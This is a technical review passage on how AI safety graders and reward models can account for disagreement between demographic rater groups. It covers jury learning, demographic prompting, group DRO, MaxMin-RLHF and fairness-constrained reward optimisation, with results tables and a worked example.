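Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, used the same toxicity ratings to predict how members of the group a text targets would rate it. A language model first identifies the groups the text targets. The system then looks up the raters who belong to those groups, and a second model predicts each rater's score from the text and a short description of the rater, including details such as age, gender, education and politics.

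The researchers also tested survey answers as a source of information about raters. The survey asked which kinds of sites people used, whether they had seen or experienced toxic content, and whether they considered it a problem.

| Information about the rater | Error on individual ratings | Error on the variance among raters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| Demographic attributes | 0.79 | 1.01 |
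| Survey answers | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Survey answers were as useful as demographic attributes, so a developer who does not want to ask raters about their race or sexuality may be able to ask about their experiences online instead. The error in predicting the average rating from members of the target group fell by 22%. A later section discusses whether those members should have the final say.

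The model given the combined information may have improved partly by recognising individuals, if the same people appeared in the training and test data. Fewer than 9% of the full profiles belonged to more than one person, so a full profile usually identifies one person. Giving the model identity numbers made its predictions worse, but Fleisig and colleagues suspect that this is because language models make poor use of arbitrary labels.

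### Routing ratings through experts

In jury learning, one network handles all raters. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, divide the work among several small networks, called experts, on the theory that people with similar backgrounds may judge texts in similar ways. Their model, DEM-MoE, joins the embeddings of the text, the rater and the rater's demographic attributes into one input v. A gate then gives each expert a weight:

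p = softmax(W · v + b)

Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The model keeps only the few experts with the highest weights, usually two or three, and adds up their outputs:

h = Σ_j p_j · E_j(v)

Here E_j(v) is the output of expert j, and a final layer turns h into a predicted rating. There are as many experts as demographic groups, but nobody assigns an expert to a group. Instead, the training loss adds several penalties to the squared error of the predictions. The penalties discourage the gate from sending everything to the same experts, push the experts to produce different outputs, and encourage the gate to use different experts for different groups, such as men and women.

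Xu and colleagues compared DEM-MoE with several alternatives, including jury learning and a version of the language model Llama that they had fine-tuned on texts and rater profiles. They calculated the average error on individual ratings separately for each attribute, such as race or age:

| Dataset | Size | Result for DEM-MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 107,620 comments | Lowest error on every attribute |
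| Offensiveness | 1,500 Reddit comments | Lowest error on every attribute except race |
| Doctor–patient communication | 2,230 excerpts | Lowest error except on gender, where it tied |
| Politeness | 3,718 emails | Tied for lowest on gender and education |
| Safety (DICES-350) | 350 conversations | Less accurate than fine-tuned Llama |

The toxicity ratings are those Gordon and colleagues used. The only safety dataset is DICES-350, with all 123 raters, and DEM-MoE did not work as intended on it. Two of the model's experts handled most of the ratings from every group, so the model had not learned to treat the groups differently. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the data, because demographic attributes predicted ratings less well in DICES-350 than in any other dataset. DEM-MoE still predicted each conversation's average rating better than jury learning, but a developer building a safety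 grader on data like DICES would have little reason to prefer it to a fine-tuned language model.

Small groups supply few ratings, so Xu and colleagues also tried to generate more by giving four language models a demographic profile and asking them to rate each text as that person would. The best of the four, a larger Llama model, had an average error of 0.49 on the three-point safety scale, compared with 0.83 for a rule that always answers with the dataset's mean. On politeness and doctor–patient communication, this rule was more accurate than all four models. The researchers compared the models only with this rule and with random ratings, so the low error on safety could come entirely from the model's general knowledge of what people consider harmful, not from the profile.

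They then trained DEM-MoE on mixtures of real and synthetic ratings. In one version, a synthetic rating counted for more if the language model had matched similar people's ratings well and if the group was rare. Synthetic ratings helped most on offensiveness and safety, made little difference on politeness and did not help on doctor–patient communication. Ratings from randomly chosen profiles helped more than ratings from profiles selected to represent different viewpoints. This suggests that having more data helped, and it gives little support to the idea that the synthetic ratings supplied missing perspectives.

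### Separate effects for rater groups and target groups

How a group rates a text may depend on which group the text is about. A developer could train a separate head for each pair of rater group and target group, but some pairs account for only about 1% of the ratings, too few to train a head well. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) proposes SAJ-MTL, a model that learns the effects of rater group and target group separately and adds them.

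Let g be the rater's group and t the target group. The model first forms a representation of the text in which both groups have left their mark:

z = h(x) + W_R · e_g + W_T · e_t

The shared encoder produces h(x) from the text. The embeddings e_g and e_t represent the two groups, and the matrices W_R and W_T convert them to the same length as h(x). Each rater group has a head u_g, and each target group has a head v_t. The predicted probability of label y is

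f(y | x, g, t) = softmax[ u_g(z) + v_t(z) ]_y

The number of heads in SAJ-MTL grows with the sum of the group counts rather than their product. Four rater groups and four target groups need eight heads instead of 16, while 20 rater groups and 30 target groups need 50 instead of 600. In the experiments, which used only four groups of each kind, SAJ-MTL had 18% fewer trainable parameters than the version with paired heads but took about 30% longer to train.

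The training loss is cross-entropy on the individual ratings. Each rating updates only the relevant parts of the model, a method called gradient routing. If a Latinx rater labels a post about Asian people, training updates only the shared encoder, the embedding and head for Latinx raters, and the embedding and head for Asian targets. Because all ratings update the encoder, a large group can still influence the predictions for a small one.

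After training, the developer chooses a priority weight π(g, t) for each rater group's judgement of texts about each target group. For any given target, the weights add up to 1. The final label is the y with the highest value of

Σ_g π(g, t) · f(y | x, g, t)

If the model's predictions for output 3 are accurate, weights of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B reproduce the pooled verdict of "safe", while equal weights give "unsafe". The developer can change the weights without retraining the model, and anyone who sees the weights can tell whose judgement decided the verdict.

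Gupta and colleagues tested SAJ-MTL on two sets of social media posts, Measuring Hate Speech (MHS) and KET, with Asian, Black, Latinx and White raters. All the reported results give full weight to the rater group that matches the target. The researchers compared SAJ-MTL with a model that receives the rater's group as extra text, based on Fleisig and colleagues' work, and with one that has a head for each target group and ignores who the raters are. On MHS, SAJ-MTL reached an F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.55 and 0.49 for the alternatives. Training on one majority label per group instead of individual ratings gave 0.64, so preserving disagreement within groups added little. When a classifier had to infer the target groups, SAJ-MTL's F1 fell to 0.59, but it still did best. It also did best on KET.

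To measure fairness, the researchers compared recall across the four groups:

| Model | Asian | Black | Latinx | White | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAJ-MTL | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Rater group as extra text | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Target group only | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The gap narrowed because recall rose in every group and rose most where it had been low. This is better than achieving equality by making the model worse for some groups, and it happened without a fairness term in the loss. But because of the priority weights, the results describe raters judging posts about their own group and don't show how well the model predicts, for example, Asian raters' judgements of posts about other people. Recall also doesn't measure false alarms, and SAJ-MTL still missed 47% of the hateful posts in the Asian column.

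All of this evidence concerns toxicity in posts that people wrote, and Gupta and colleagues did not test SAJ-MTL on model outputs. Many of the outputs that divide safety raters, such as medical advice, are not about any demographic group. The model's target-group half would not help with these outputs unless a developer replaced it, for example with the output's topic.

### What a rater's group can and cannot predict

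*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) raises the main objection to these methods. It reports that adding a layer for each demographic group to networks that already modelled individual raters did not significantly improve the detection of toxic content. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average explains the behaviour of its members.

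Orlikowski and others reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with fine-tuned language models. Xu and colleagues report that the models given rater profiles did better than those given text alone, but not because of the demographic information. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) also report, in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, that a person's past ratings predict their judgements better than demographic labels do.

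This is a strong argument against using a demographic profile to predict an individual's ratings. Once a model has been trained on enough of a person's ratings, it can learn, for example, that this person is strict about insults, and adding the person's age or race helps little. The success of jury learning does not contradict this, because its experiments did not include a model that used individual raters without group information.

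Groups can still differ in their average judgements even if this finding holds, as the worked example shows. Suppose a grader predicts individual ratings of output 3, where "unsafe" counts as 1 and "safe" as 0. If it uses the pooled share of 0.40 for everyone, its mean squared error is 0.24. If it uses 0.3 for A and 0.8 for B, that error falls only to 0.20, because people within each group still disagree. But the error in its estimate of B's average falls from 40 percentage points to zero.

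Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, make this argument in general terms. They treat a rating as the sum of three parts:

y = c(x) + δ(x, profile) + ε

A rating has three parts: how people in general would judge the text, a shift associated with the rater's profile, and everything particular to the individual, ε. Averaging n ratings from raters with the same profile divides the variance of ε by n but leaves the shift unchanged. A small difference between groups can therefore be invisible in individual ratings but clear in averages.

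The researchers also estimated that no single attribute explains more than 1.7% of the disagreement about a given text in DICES. If the variance of individual ratings is about 0.2, 1.7% corresponds to a typical difference of about 6 percentage points between a group's share of "unsafe" ratings and the whole pool's. Differences of that size could matter to a fairness test over many outputs, although groups differ far more on some outputs and hardly at all on others.

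Wang and colleagues then asked language models to judge texts from DICES and two datasets of offensive language, with and without the rater's profile. In one version, the model also had to reason about how the profile might affect the rater's reaction. The averages for nine prompted models were:

| Information | Accuracy on individual ratings | Squared error on group shares | Squared error on pooled shares |
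|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 58.7% | 0.263 | 0.191 |
| Profile | 58.9% | 0.230 | 0.132 |
| Profile and reasoning about it | 58.8% | 0.235 | 0.128 |

Accuracy here is balanced, giving equal weight to the offensive and inoffensive labels. Profiles made almost no difference to individual predictions but reduced the error on group shares, as the theory predicts.

However, the improvement was largest for the pool as a whole, where differences between groups mostly cancel out. This suggests that the profiles mainly helped the models estimate how people in general would react, and the researchers found directly that the profiles improved this estimate. Varying the profiles may also have reduced the error mechanically. Without a profile, a model receives the same input for every rater, and if it gives the same yes-or-no answer each time, its estimate of the share is always 0 or 1. Varying the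 profile varies the answers and moves the estimate towards the middle, which reduces the squared error on contested texts even if the variation is unrelated to real differences. When the researchers converted group shares into yes-or-no labels, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point with prompting and fell slightly in models trained for the task.

If each rater has labelled many outputs, developers can also model both individuals and groups by using the separate rater heads from the previous section and averaging their predictions within each group.

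### Asking a language model to judge as a group member

The simplest way to predict a group's judgement is to prompt a grader to answer as a member of that group, such as a Black woman. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* reported in 2023 that this method was not yet effective. It also found that when models were given no profile, their politeness and offensiveness ratings were closer to those of White raters than to those of Black or Asian raters.

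Occhipinti and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 23 models whose weights are openly available. The tasks were to rate the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets, each on a five-point scale. The researchers left out DICES because its scale and age categories did not match the others. They read off the probability that a model gave to each point on the scale and compared this distribution with the ratings from the relevant group. The similarity score is

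s = 1 − EMD / 4

The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how many points it has to move. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a drop of 0.05 equals moving a fifth of the probability one point further away.

Without a profile, the models matched White and college-educated raters best, and men and women about equally well. Adding a profile improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models, which have only learned to predict text. Among the 12 models further trained to follow instructions, the kind developers use as prompted graders, the average effect was close to zero. But profiles brought these models slightly closer to White raters and men, and moved them away from Black and Asian raters and women. The harm was greatest on offensiveness, where the score fell by 0.074 for Black raters and by 0.087 for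 Black women.

To find the cause, the researchers compared how much each group's average rating differed from the pool's with how much the profile changed the model's rating. These are the results for offensiveness in the instruction-trained models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group | Actual difference from the pool | Change caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
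| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as the whole pool did, but the models raised their ratings considerably when told to answer as a woman. When told to answer as a Black person, the models changed their ratings in the right direction but by about 50% too much. Occhipinti and colleagues think the models were applying a stereotype of who takes offence. The more a profile raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the further those ratings moved from the ratings of the group the model was supposed to represent.

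On politeness, by contrast, profiles usually helped, because the models had rated the emails as much less polite than people did and almost any profile raised their ratings. A developer could mistake this general correction for evidence that the grader can predict how a particular group would judge. One way to check is to give the grader the wrong profile. If its match with Black raters improves just as much when the prompt describes an Asian rater, the improvement does not come from information about the group.

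Each text had only about six ratings on average, so a single group's distribution often comes from two or three people. The researchers repeated their main comparisons with a measure less sensitive to small samples and found the same pattern. More detailed profiles are unlikely to solve the problem, since combining race and gender made the harm worse for Black women. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), a study of five smaller models, also warns that adding attributes can reduce agreement with people.

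### Estimating a group's share directly

Instead of asking a model to play a member of a group, a developer can ask what percentage of the group would object. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, argue that for this question language models are often better than people. Neither a person nor a model can observe the group's average judgement, so both have to estimate it. If k estimates each have bias μ and variance V, and their errors have correlation γ, the mean squared error of their average is

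μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Only the last term shrinks as k grows. People's estimates vary a lot, so averaging several of them helps at first. A model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a single answer is relatively reliable, but asking again does little to correct the model's bias.

The researchers tested this by asking people and several language models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic. They compared the estimates with toxicity judgements from at least 50 other people in that group. A single answer from any of three GPT models was more accurate on average than a single person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate how many would find a comment toxic, and they were less accurate when estimating the views of another gender, especially when women estimated men's views.

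For women's judgements, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average rating from three to five women. This is useful for datasets with one or two raters per group, but it is still imprecise. If 40% of a group would object to an output, the average of three to five ratings is typically off by 22 to 28 percentage points, which is too large an error to detect a 6-point difference on a single output.

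Amin and colleagues also used DICES-350, but only to study the models, because nobody had collected human estimates of other groups' judgements for it. Their evidence that models outperform people therefore comes only from the toxicity comments. They still recommend human raters for small or very specific groups that models have little information about, and for cases where people's participation matters in its own right.

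These results are compatible with the failures of demographic prompting, because a model that estimates people's general reactions well can beat a single rater at predicting women's average judgement, even if it cannot predict how women's judgements differ from men's. Amin and colleagues tested sensitivity to group differences separately and found conditions in which people still outperformed models. GPT-4's failure to identify which racial group had rated a DICES conversation more unsafe also suggests that models can be weak at predicting group differences.

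The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps. Amin and colleagues found that turning on a model's built-in reasoning could make its estimates worse, because the model began to apply its own criteria for toxicity instead of estimating how people would respond. Wang and colleagues got better estimates of general opinion and of group shifts when they told models to reason about the rater's background. The results may differ because of what the models reasoned about, but the studies also used different models and tasks, so a developer would have to test both approaches on safety ratings.

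Such a test should measure the differences between groups as well as the error for each group. In the worked example, a grader that predicts 0.40 for both groups on output 3 is only 10 points off for A, the larger group, and could look accurate on average. Comparing the predicted difference of zero between B and A with the recorded difference of 50 points would expose the failure.

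## How does training for the worst-served group change a grader?

A developer who needs one score for each output, rather than a separate prediction for each rater group, can still change which errors count most during training. Group DRO minimises the loss for whichever group has the highest loss. This usually moves the scores towards the ratings of the group that training on average loss serves worst.

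No published study appears to have trained a safety grader for its worst-served rater group. The case for doing so rests on mathematics and on experiments with related tasks, such as classifying photographs, predicting survey answers and learning which chatbot answers people prefer.

### The group DRO algorithm

In the earlier notation, group DRO solves

min_f max_g L_g(f)

A simple approach would be to find the worst-served group at each step and train on that group alone. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that an algorithm of this kind could be unstable, so they let the emphasis shift gradually. They rewrite the problem as

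min_f max_v Σ_g v_g · L_g(f)

where the training weights v_g are never negative and add up to 1. The solution is the same, because the weighted loss is highest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. In simplified form, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every group a starting weight.
2. Take a batch of labelled examples and compute each group's loss, L_g.
3. Multiply each weight v_g by exp(η · L_g), where η sets how fast the weights change.
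4. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss Σ_g v_g · L_g, then return to step 2.

If one group's loss is 0.1 higher than another's and η is 1, its weight grows by about 10.5% relative to the other's at each step, and it keeps growing as long as its loss stays higher. The extra calculation adds less than 5% to the training time. For simple models whose loss is convex (it has no separate valleys where training can get stuck), Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss. The proof does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex.

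### Squared error on the third output

The worked example shows what this does to a score. On output 3, 30% of group A and 80% of group B answered "unsafe", and A supplied 80% of the ratings. If the loss is squared error, a score of f gives group g a loss of

(f − q_g)² + q_g · (1 − q_g)

The first term depends on how far the score is from the group's share. The second comes from disagreement within the group, and no score can reduce it. It is 0.21 for group A and 0.16 for group B.

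| What training minimises | Score | Loss for A | Loss for B | Average loss | Distance from A's share | Distance from B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 10 points | 40 points |
| Worst-group loss | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 20 points | 30 points |
| Largest excess loss | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 25 points | 25 points |

Starting from the average-loss solution, group DRO raises B's weight from 0.2 to 0.4, at which point the two groups' losses are equal and the weights stop changing. Each rating from B then counts about 2.7 times as much as a rating from A. The worst-group loss falls from 0.32 to 0.25, and the average loss rises from 0.24 to 0.25. Outputs 1 and 2 do not affect this result, because the two groups rated them identically.

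If the groups lean in opposite directions and differ only on this output, group DRO will give it 0.50 whether 80% or 99% of B objects. At 0.50, a "safe" rating and an "unsafe" rating both produce a loss of 0.25, so every group has the same loss however its members rate the output.

Group DRO can even move a score away from the group whose ratings are already furthest from it. Suppose that half of A and everyone in B call an output unsafe. Average-loss training gives a score of 0.60, which is 10 points from the share of A who call it unsafe and 40 points from B's share. A's loss is still higher than B's, at 0.26 compared with 0.16, because A's members disagree with one another. Group DRO therefore treats A as the worst-served group and lowers the score to 0.50, which matches A's share but is 50 points from B's.

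In DICES-350, White raters were the most likely to give their group's most common answer, so the other groups would probably have higher losses even under a grader that suited every group equally well. Group DRO could shift weight away from White raters for that reason alone.

A developer can correct for this by subtracting the lowest loss that any grader could achieve for each group, L*_g, and minimising the largest excess:

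min_f max_g [ L_g(f) − L*_g ]

On output 3, this gives 0.55, halfway between the two groups. L*_g is unknown, so the developer has to estimate it, for example by training a separate model on each group's ratings. The estimate will be poor for a group with few ratings.

With a cut-off of one half, the verdict is "safe" for average loss, a tie for worst-group loss and "unsafe" for excess loss. Whichever objective is used, a single score is at least 25 points from one group's share, because the two shares are 50 points apart. A grader that predicts each group's share separately avoids this error, but someone must then decide how to use two conflicting predictions.

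Worst-group training also controls only a group's average loss over all outputs. A grader could have the same average loss for both groups and still fit B badly on medical advice, as long as it fitted B well on other topics.

### Why large networks also need regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets in which a superficial feature is correlated with the correct label. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, the model must recognise blond hair in photographs, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model must decide how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" usually occur when the sentences contradict each other.

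With default settings, both kinds of training fitted almost every training example, including at least 99% of those in the worst group. Group DRO therefore had almost no remaining loss to redistribute. On new images and sentences, however, the networks still did badly on the rare groups. Group DRO worked much better with regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. One form is early stopping, which ends training before the fit is perfect. The figures below are for accuracy on the worst-served group in new data:

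| Dataset | Average loss, default settings | Group DRO, default settings | Average loss, early stopping | Group DRO, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Early stopping alone did not help the worst group, and on the two image datasets it made that group's results much worse. A model that cannot fit every training example will make some errors, and average-loss training left them in the rare groups. Group DRO prevented this, but its average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than that of average-loss training stopped early. A penalty on large parameters, 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than usual, had a similar effect on the image datasets but did not help on MultiNLI.

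Small groups also tend to lose more accuracy between training and new data. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. The researchers therefore added C / √n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples from the group and C is a constant that the developer chooses. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

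Giving each group equal influence from the start is simpler than adjusting the weights during training. On Waterbirds it did nearly as well as group DRO, scoring 88.0% on the worst group compared with 91.4%. But on MultiNLI it scored only 64.8%, compared with 77.7%, because the model fitted the rarest group very closely at the expense of the others. Equal weights do not account for some groups being harder to fit.

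Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI define groups by content rather than by rater. Each example belongs to one group, and a model that recognised birds perfectly would serve all the Waterbirds groups perfectly. Rater groups can disagree about the same output, in which case a grader that agrees with one group must disagree with another. Improvements of 40 or 60 points on such benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to how much group DRO could help a safety grader.

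With one rating per output, a safety grader could memorise every label, as the image classifiers did. If several people rated each output and disagreed, a single score could not match both a "safe" and an "unsafe" rating. The losses would then stay above zero, and group DRO would have differences to work on even if the grader had memorised the training outputs. Regularisation would probably still be useful, because the grader might learn how B rated those outputs without learning to predict B's ratings of new ones.

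### Group Robust Preference Optimization

For a reward model, L_g is the average error in predicting which of two outputs the members of group g preferred. A developer could apply the group DRO algorithm to this loss without other changes. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, start from this objective, but train a language model on the preferences directly and skip the separate reward model. The language model has an implied score for each output y to a prompt x:

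s(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π is the probability that the trained model produces the output, π_ref is the same probability before this training, and β is a constant. Training raises the implied score of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. Group Robust Preference Optimization minimises the resulting loss for the worst-served group, with nearly the same weight updates that Sagawa and colleagues used. It also divides by each group's size, so that groups with fewer comparisons are not at a disadvantage.

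The researchers first tested the method on simulated preferences from two groups. It reduced the worst-served group's loss compared with ordinary training, whether the groups differed in size, preferences or both. Weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size corrected only for the difference in size.

The researchers then trained Gemma-2B, a small open-weight language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the preferred output was the country's most popular answer, and the rejected output was another answer drawn at random. Compared with the same training without group weights, Group Robust Preference Optimization reduced the model's loss and improved its accuracy for the worst-served country, and narrowed the gap between countries.

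The method gave more weight to two countries on which the model had done badly from the start. These are Egypt and Japan, if the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them. Japan supplied more data than any other country, so giving extra weight only to small groups would have made Japan's position worse.

The method in this experiment adds the group's name to the prompt, so it does not test a shared score. The model can score the same output differently for Egypt and Japan. Worst-group training helps such a model learn all the groups well, but a grader that receives only the output would have to give one score as a compromise between groups. The data also keep only each country's most popular answer, which removes disagreement within the country, as a majority label does.

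Ramesh and colleagues warn that their objective may be too conservative and lower average performance. They also expect little benefit when the groups are similar in size and equally hard to learn. They propose a setting that trades worst-group performance against the average for cases where the worst-served group matters less, but do not say how a developer should choose it.

### MaxMin-RLHF and the limits of one reward model

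Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward model trained on pooled preferences cannot match a group with distinctive preferences. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model's scores guide the training of a language model.) Let φ* be the parameters that best fit the pooled preferences and φ_u the parameters that best fit group u. If u supplies a share w_u of the preferences, then

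‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε · (1 − w_u) / 4D

The constant D limits the size of the numbers that represent an output. With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their preferences. It is 0 if they always choose alike and grows as their choices differ more. The mismatch is therefore greatest for a small group with unusual preferences. A second result shows that a language model trained on the pooled reward model must also fall short of one trained for group u alone, and the gap grows with the same factor, 1 − w_u.

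The same factor appears in the worked example. The pooled share on output 3 differs from A's share by 0.2 × 50 = 10 points and from B's by 0.8 × 50 = 40 points. The theorem that Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result applies only to reward models that average over the pool. Worst-group training would divide the mismatch differently, but no single reward model could remove it for both groups if they disagree.

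To show the effect in practice, the researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of people with different preferences between chatbot answers. They varied the ratio of the groups in the training data and measured how often one reward model predicted each group's choices:

| Majority to minority in training | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy on a test set with the same ratio |
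|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

The last column is a weighted average of the two before it. At 10:1, a developer who tested the reward model on data with the same ratio would find an accuracy of 68.9%, slightly higher than with balanced groups, even though the model does worse than guessing for the minority. Most of the minority's loss in accuracy already appears at 2:1.

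MaxMin-RLHF replaces the single reward model with one for each group. It does not need to know who belongs to which group. It assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it and repeats both steps. With two simulated groups, the assignments were correct after four rounds. The method then trains a language model to maximise the reward of the group that is currently worst off:

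max_π min_u E[ r_u(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r_u is the reward model for group u, and the last term keeps the language model close to its starting point. In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated preferences favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. GPT-2 learned to write positive but long reviews when trained with a single reward model, and reviews that were both positive and short when trained with MaxMin-RLHF.

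In a larger test, GPT-4 compared the answers of trained models with those of the original 7-billion-parameter model. Across three pairs of simulated groups, the minority preferred the MaxMin-RLHF model's answers to the original's 56 to 60% of the time, compared with 45 to 46% for a model trained with a single reward model on 10:1 data. The majority's preference rates were about the same for both trained models, so helping the minority did not clearly hurt the majority.

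This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because MaxMin-RLHF appears to have been trained on an even mix of the two groups. Its advantage for the second group was 8, 2 and 3 points over a single reward model also trained on an even mix. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so these differences could be due to chance.

A language model trained with MaxMin-RLHF can write a different answer that suits both groups, such as a review that is short and positive, but a grader has to score the output it receives. If the groups disagree about that output, there may be no score that suits both. A developer could use the separate reward models from MaxMin-RLHF as graders, but would then need a rule for combining their scores.

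### Equalising the groups

Another approach is to limit the differences between groups instead of improving the result for the worst one. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, train a reward model to minimise its ordinary average loss under the condition

| m_1 − m_i | ≤ γ_i for every group i

For each group i, m_i is the average probability that the reward model gives to the outputs the group's members preferred. Group 1 is the reference group, and γ_i is the largest difference between m_i and m_1 that the developer will tolerate. Training adds a penalty whenever a group's difference exceeds its limit, and raises the penalty until the difference is within the limit. If the groups are rater groups, this condition is close to requiring equal accuracy for each group.

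The researchers call this version demographic parity. A second version applies the limit separately to pairs the model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks wrongly. A third compares people only with others who share an attribute that may legitimately affect the answer, such as age in an educational setting.

Equalising losses across groups can make every group worse off. Suppose 60% of group A and 90% of group B call an output unsafe. With squared error, a score of 0.60 gives losses of 0.24 for A and 0.18 for B. The losses are equal only at a score of 0.50, where both are 0.25. Group DRO would give a score of 0.60, because it minimises the larger of the two losses regardless of how low the other is.

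A reward model that gave every output the same score would satisfy the demographic parity condition, because it would assign a probability of one half to every preference. Only the ordinary loss prevents this outcome. A developer who uses such a condition should therefore report each group's accuracy as well as the gap between groups.

Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of preferences between chatbot answers that is grouped by sociodemographic attributes. They evaluated the models on BBQ, which includes questions without enough information to answer them and checks whether a model relies on a stereotype instead. For Gemma-2-2b, a small open-weight model, the demographic parity version reduced the bias score on these questions from 14.73 to 6.81, while accuracy fell only from 63.9% to 63.2%. The bias score fell less for two other small models, from 11.9 to 9.2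 and from 11.4 to 9.1.

BBQ tests how a model treats the people a question is about, so these results measure fairness to target groups and do not show that the method makes a grader fairer to raters. Some of the improvement may also come from the extra training, because the baseline was the original language model, not a reward model trained on PRISM without the fairness condition. A separate test on census data about employment compared the method with a standard classifier. The method reduced the gap between groups from 0.037 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy, but employment records have a correct answer and safety ratings may not.

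### Comparing each group with its own best result

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, set a separate standard for every group. They consider a prompt with a fixed list of possible answers, and a system that chooses among the answers with certain probabilities. A group's welfare is the average value its members get from the answers they receive. The measure of failure is

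distortion = welfare under the group's best fixed probabilities / welfare under the system

A distortion of 1 means that the system does as well for the group as the best single set of probabilities would. Like excess loss, this measure does not penalise a system for serving a group that is hard to please. Unlike a worst-group objective, it provides a guarantee for every group. If one group dislikes all the answers, a system can meet a worst-group objective by making that group's result as good as possible, even if it could still do much better for the others.

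The algorithm keeps a set of probabilities and a weight for each group. A user who belongs to several groups, such as a woman over 60, gets a weighted mixture of those groups' probabilities. After each user chooses between two answers, the algorithm updates only that user's groups. A group's statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of its members who took part, so a group with a quarter as many participants has about twice the error.

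The guaranteed limit on distortion depends on how reliably people choose the answer they value more. For fairly reliable choices (β = 4 in the paper's notation), the limit is about 2.07, which would allow a group to receive less than half of its best possible welfare. Results in the experiments were much better. Brodkey and colleagues used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people and simulated one choice per person. They measured the distortion of the worst-served of six overlapping groups:

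| Method | Worst-group distortion, coffee | Worst-group distortion, answers to a science question |
|---|---|---|
| Separate probabilities for each group | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm without group information | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| All options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Nash learning from human feedback chooses a set of probabilities over the options that no other set would beat in a vote of the whole population. On coffee, it served the worst-served group less well than picking a coffee at random, because it favoured the majority's taste. Random choice did badly on the science question, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong. A language model had simulated the ratings for that question. The researchers deliberately included groups whose tastes differed from the average, so the benefit of training for the worst-served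 group might be smaller for other groups.

The guarantee depends on giving different people different answers, and the system must know each user's groups when it is in use. A safety grader that gives everyone the same verdict cannot provide this guarantee. On output 3, for example, no algorithm can find a single score close to the best one for both A and B. The approach would suit a grader that reports separate scores, or a product whose safety settings vary between users.

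### Limiting the influence of one group

Careless ratings do more harm under worst-group training than under average-loss training. If the worked example had a third group, C, whose members answered at random, half of them would call each output unsafe. C's loss would be at its minimum, 0.25, only if the grader scored every output 0.50. Those scores would also give A and B a loss of 0.25. Group DRO would therefore give all three outputs a score of 0.50, however few ratings C supplied, even though A and B agree almost completely on the first two.

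Minimising the largest excess loss gives scores of about 0.26, 0.74 and 0.55 in the same situation. Outputs 1 and 2 keep the right verdicts, but the random group still has about 41% of the influence. A developer should therefore check for careless raters before using either objective.

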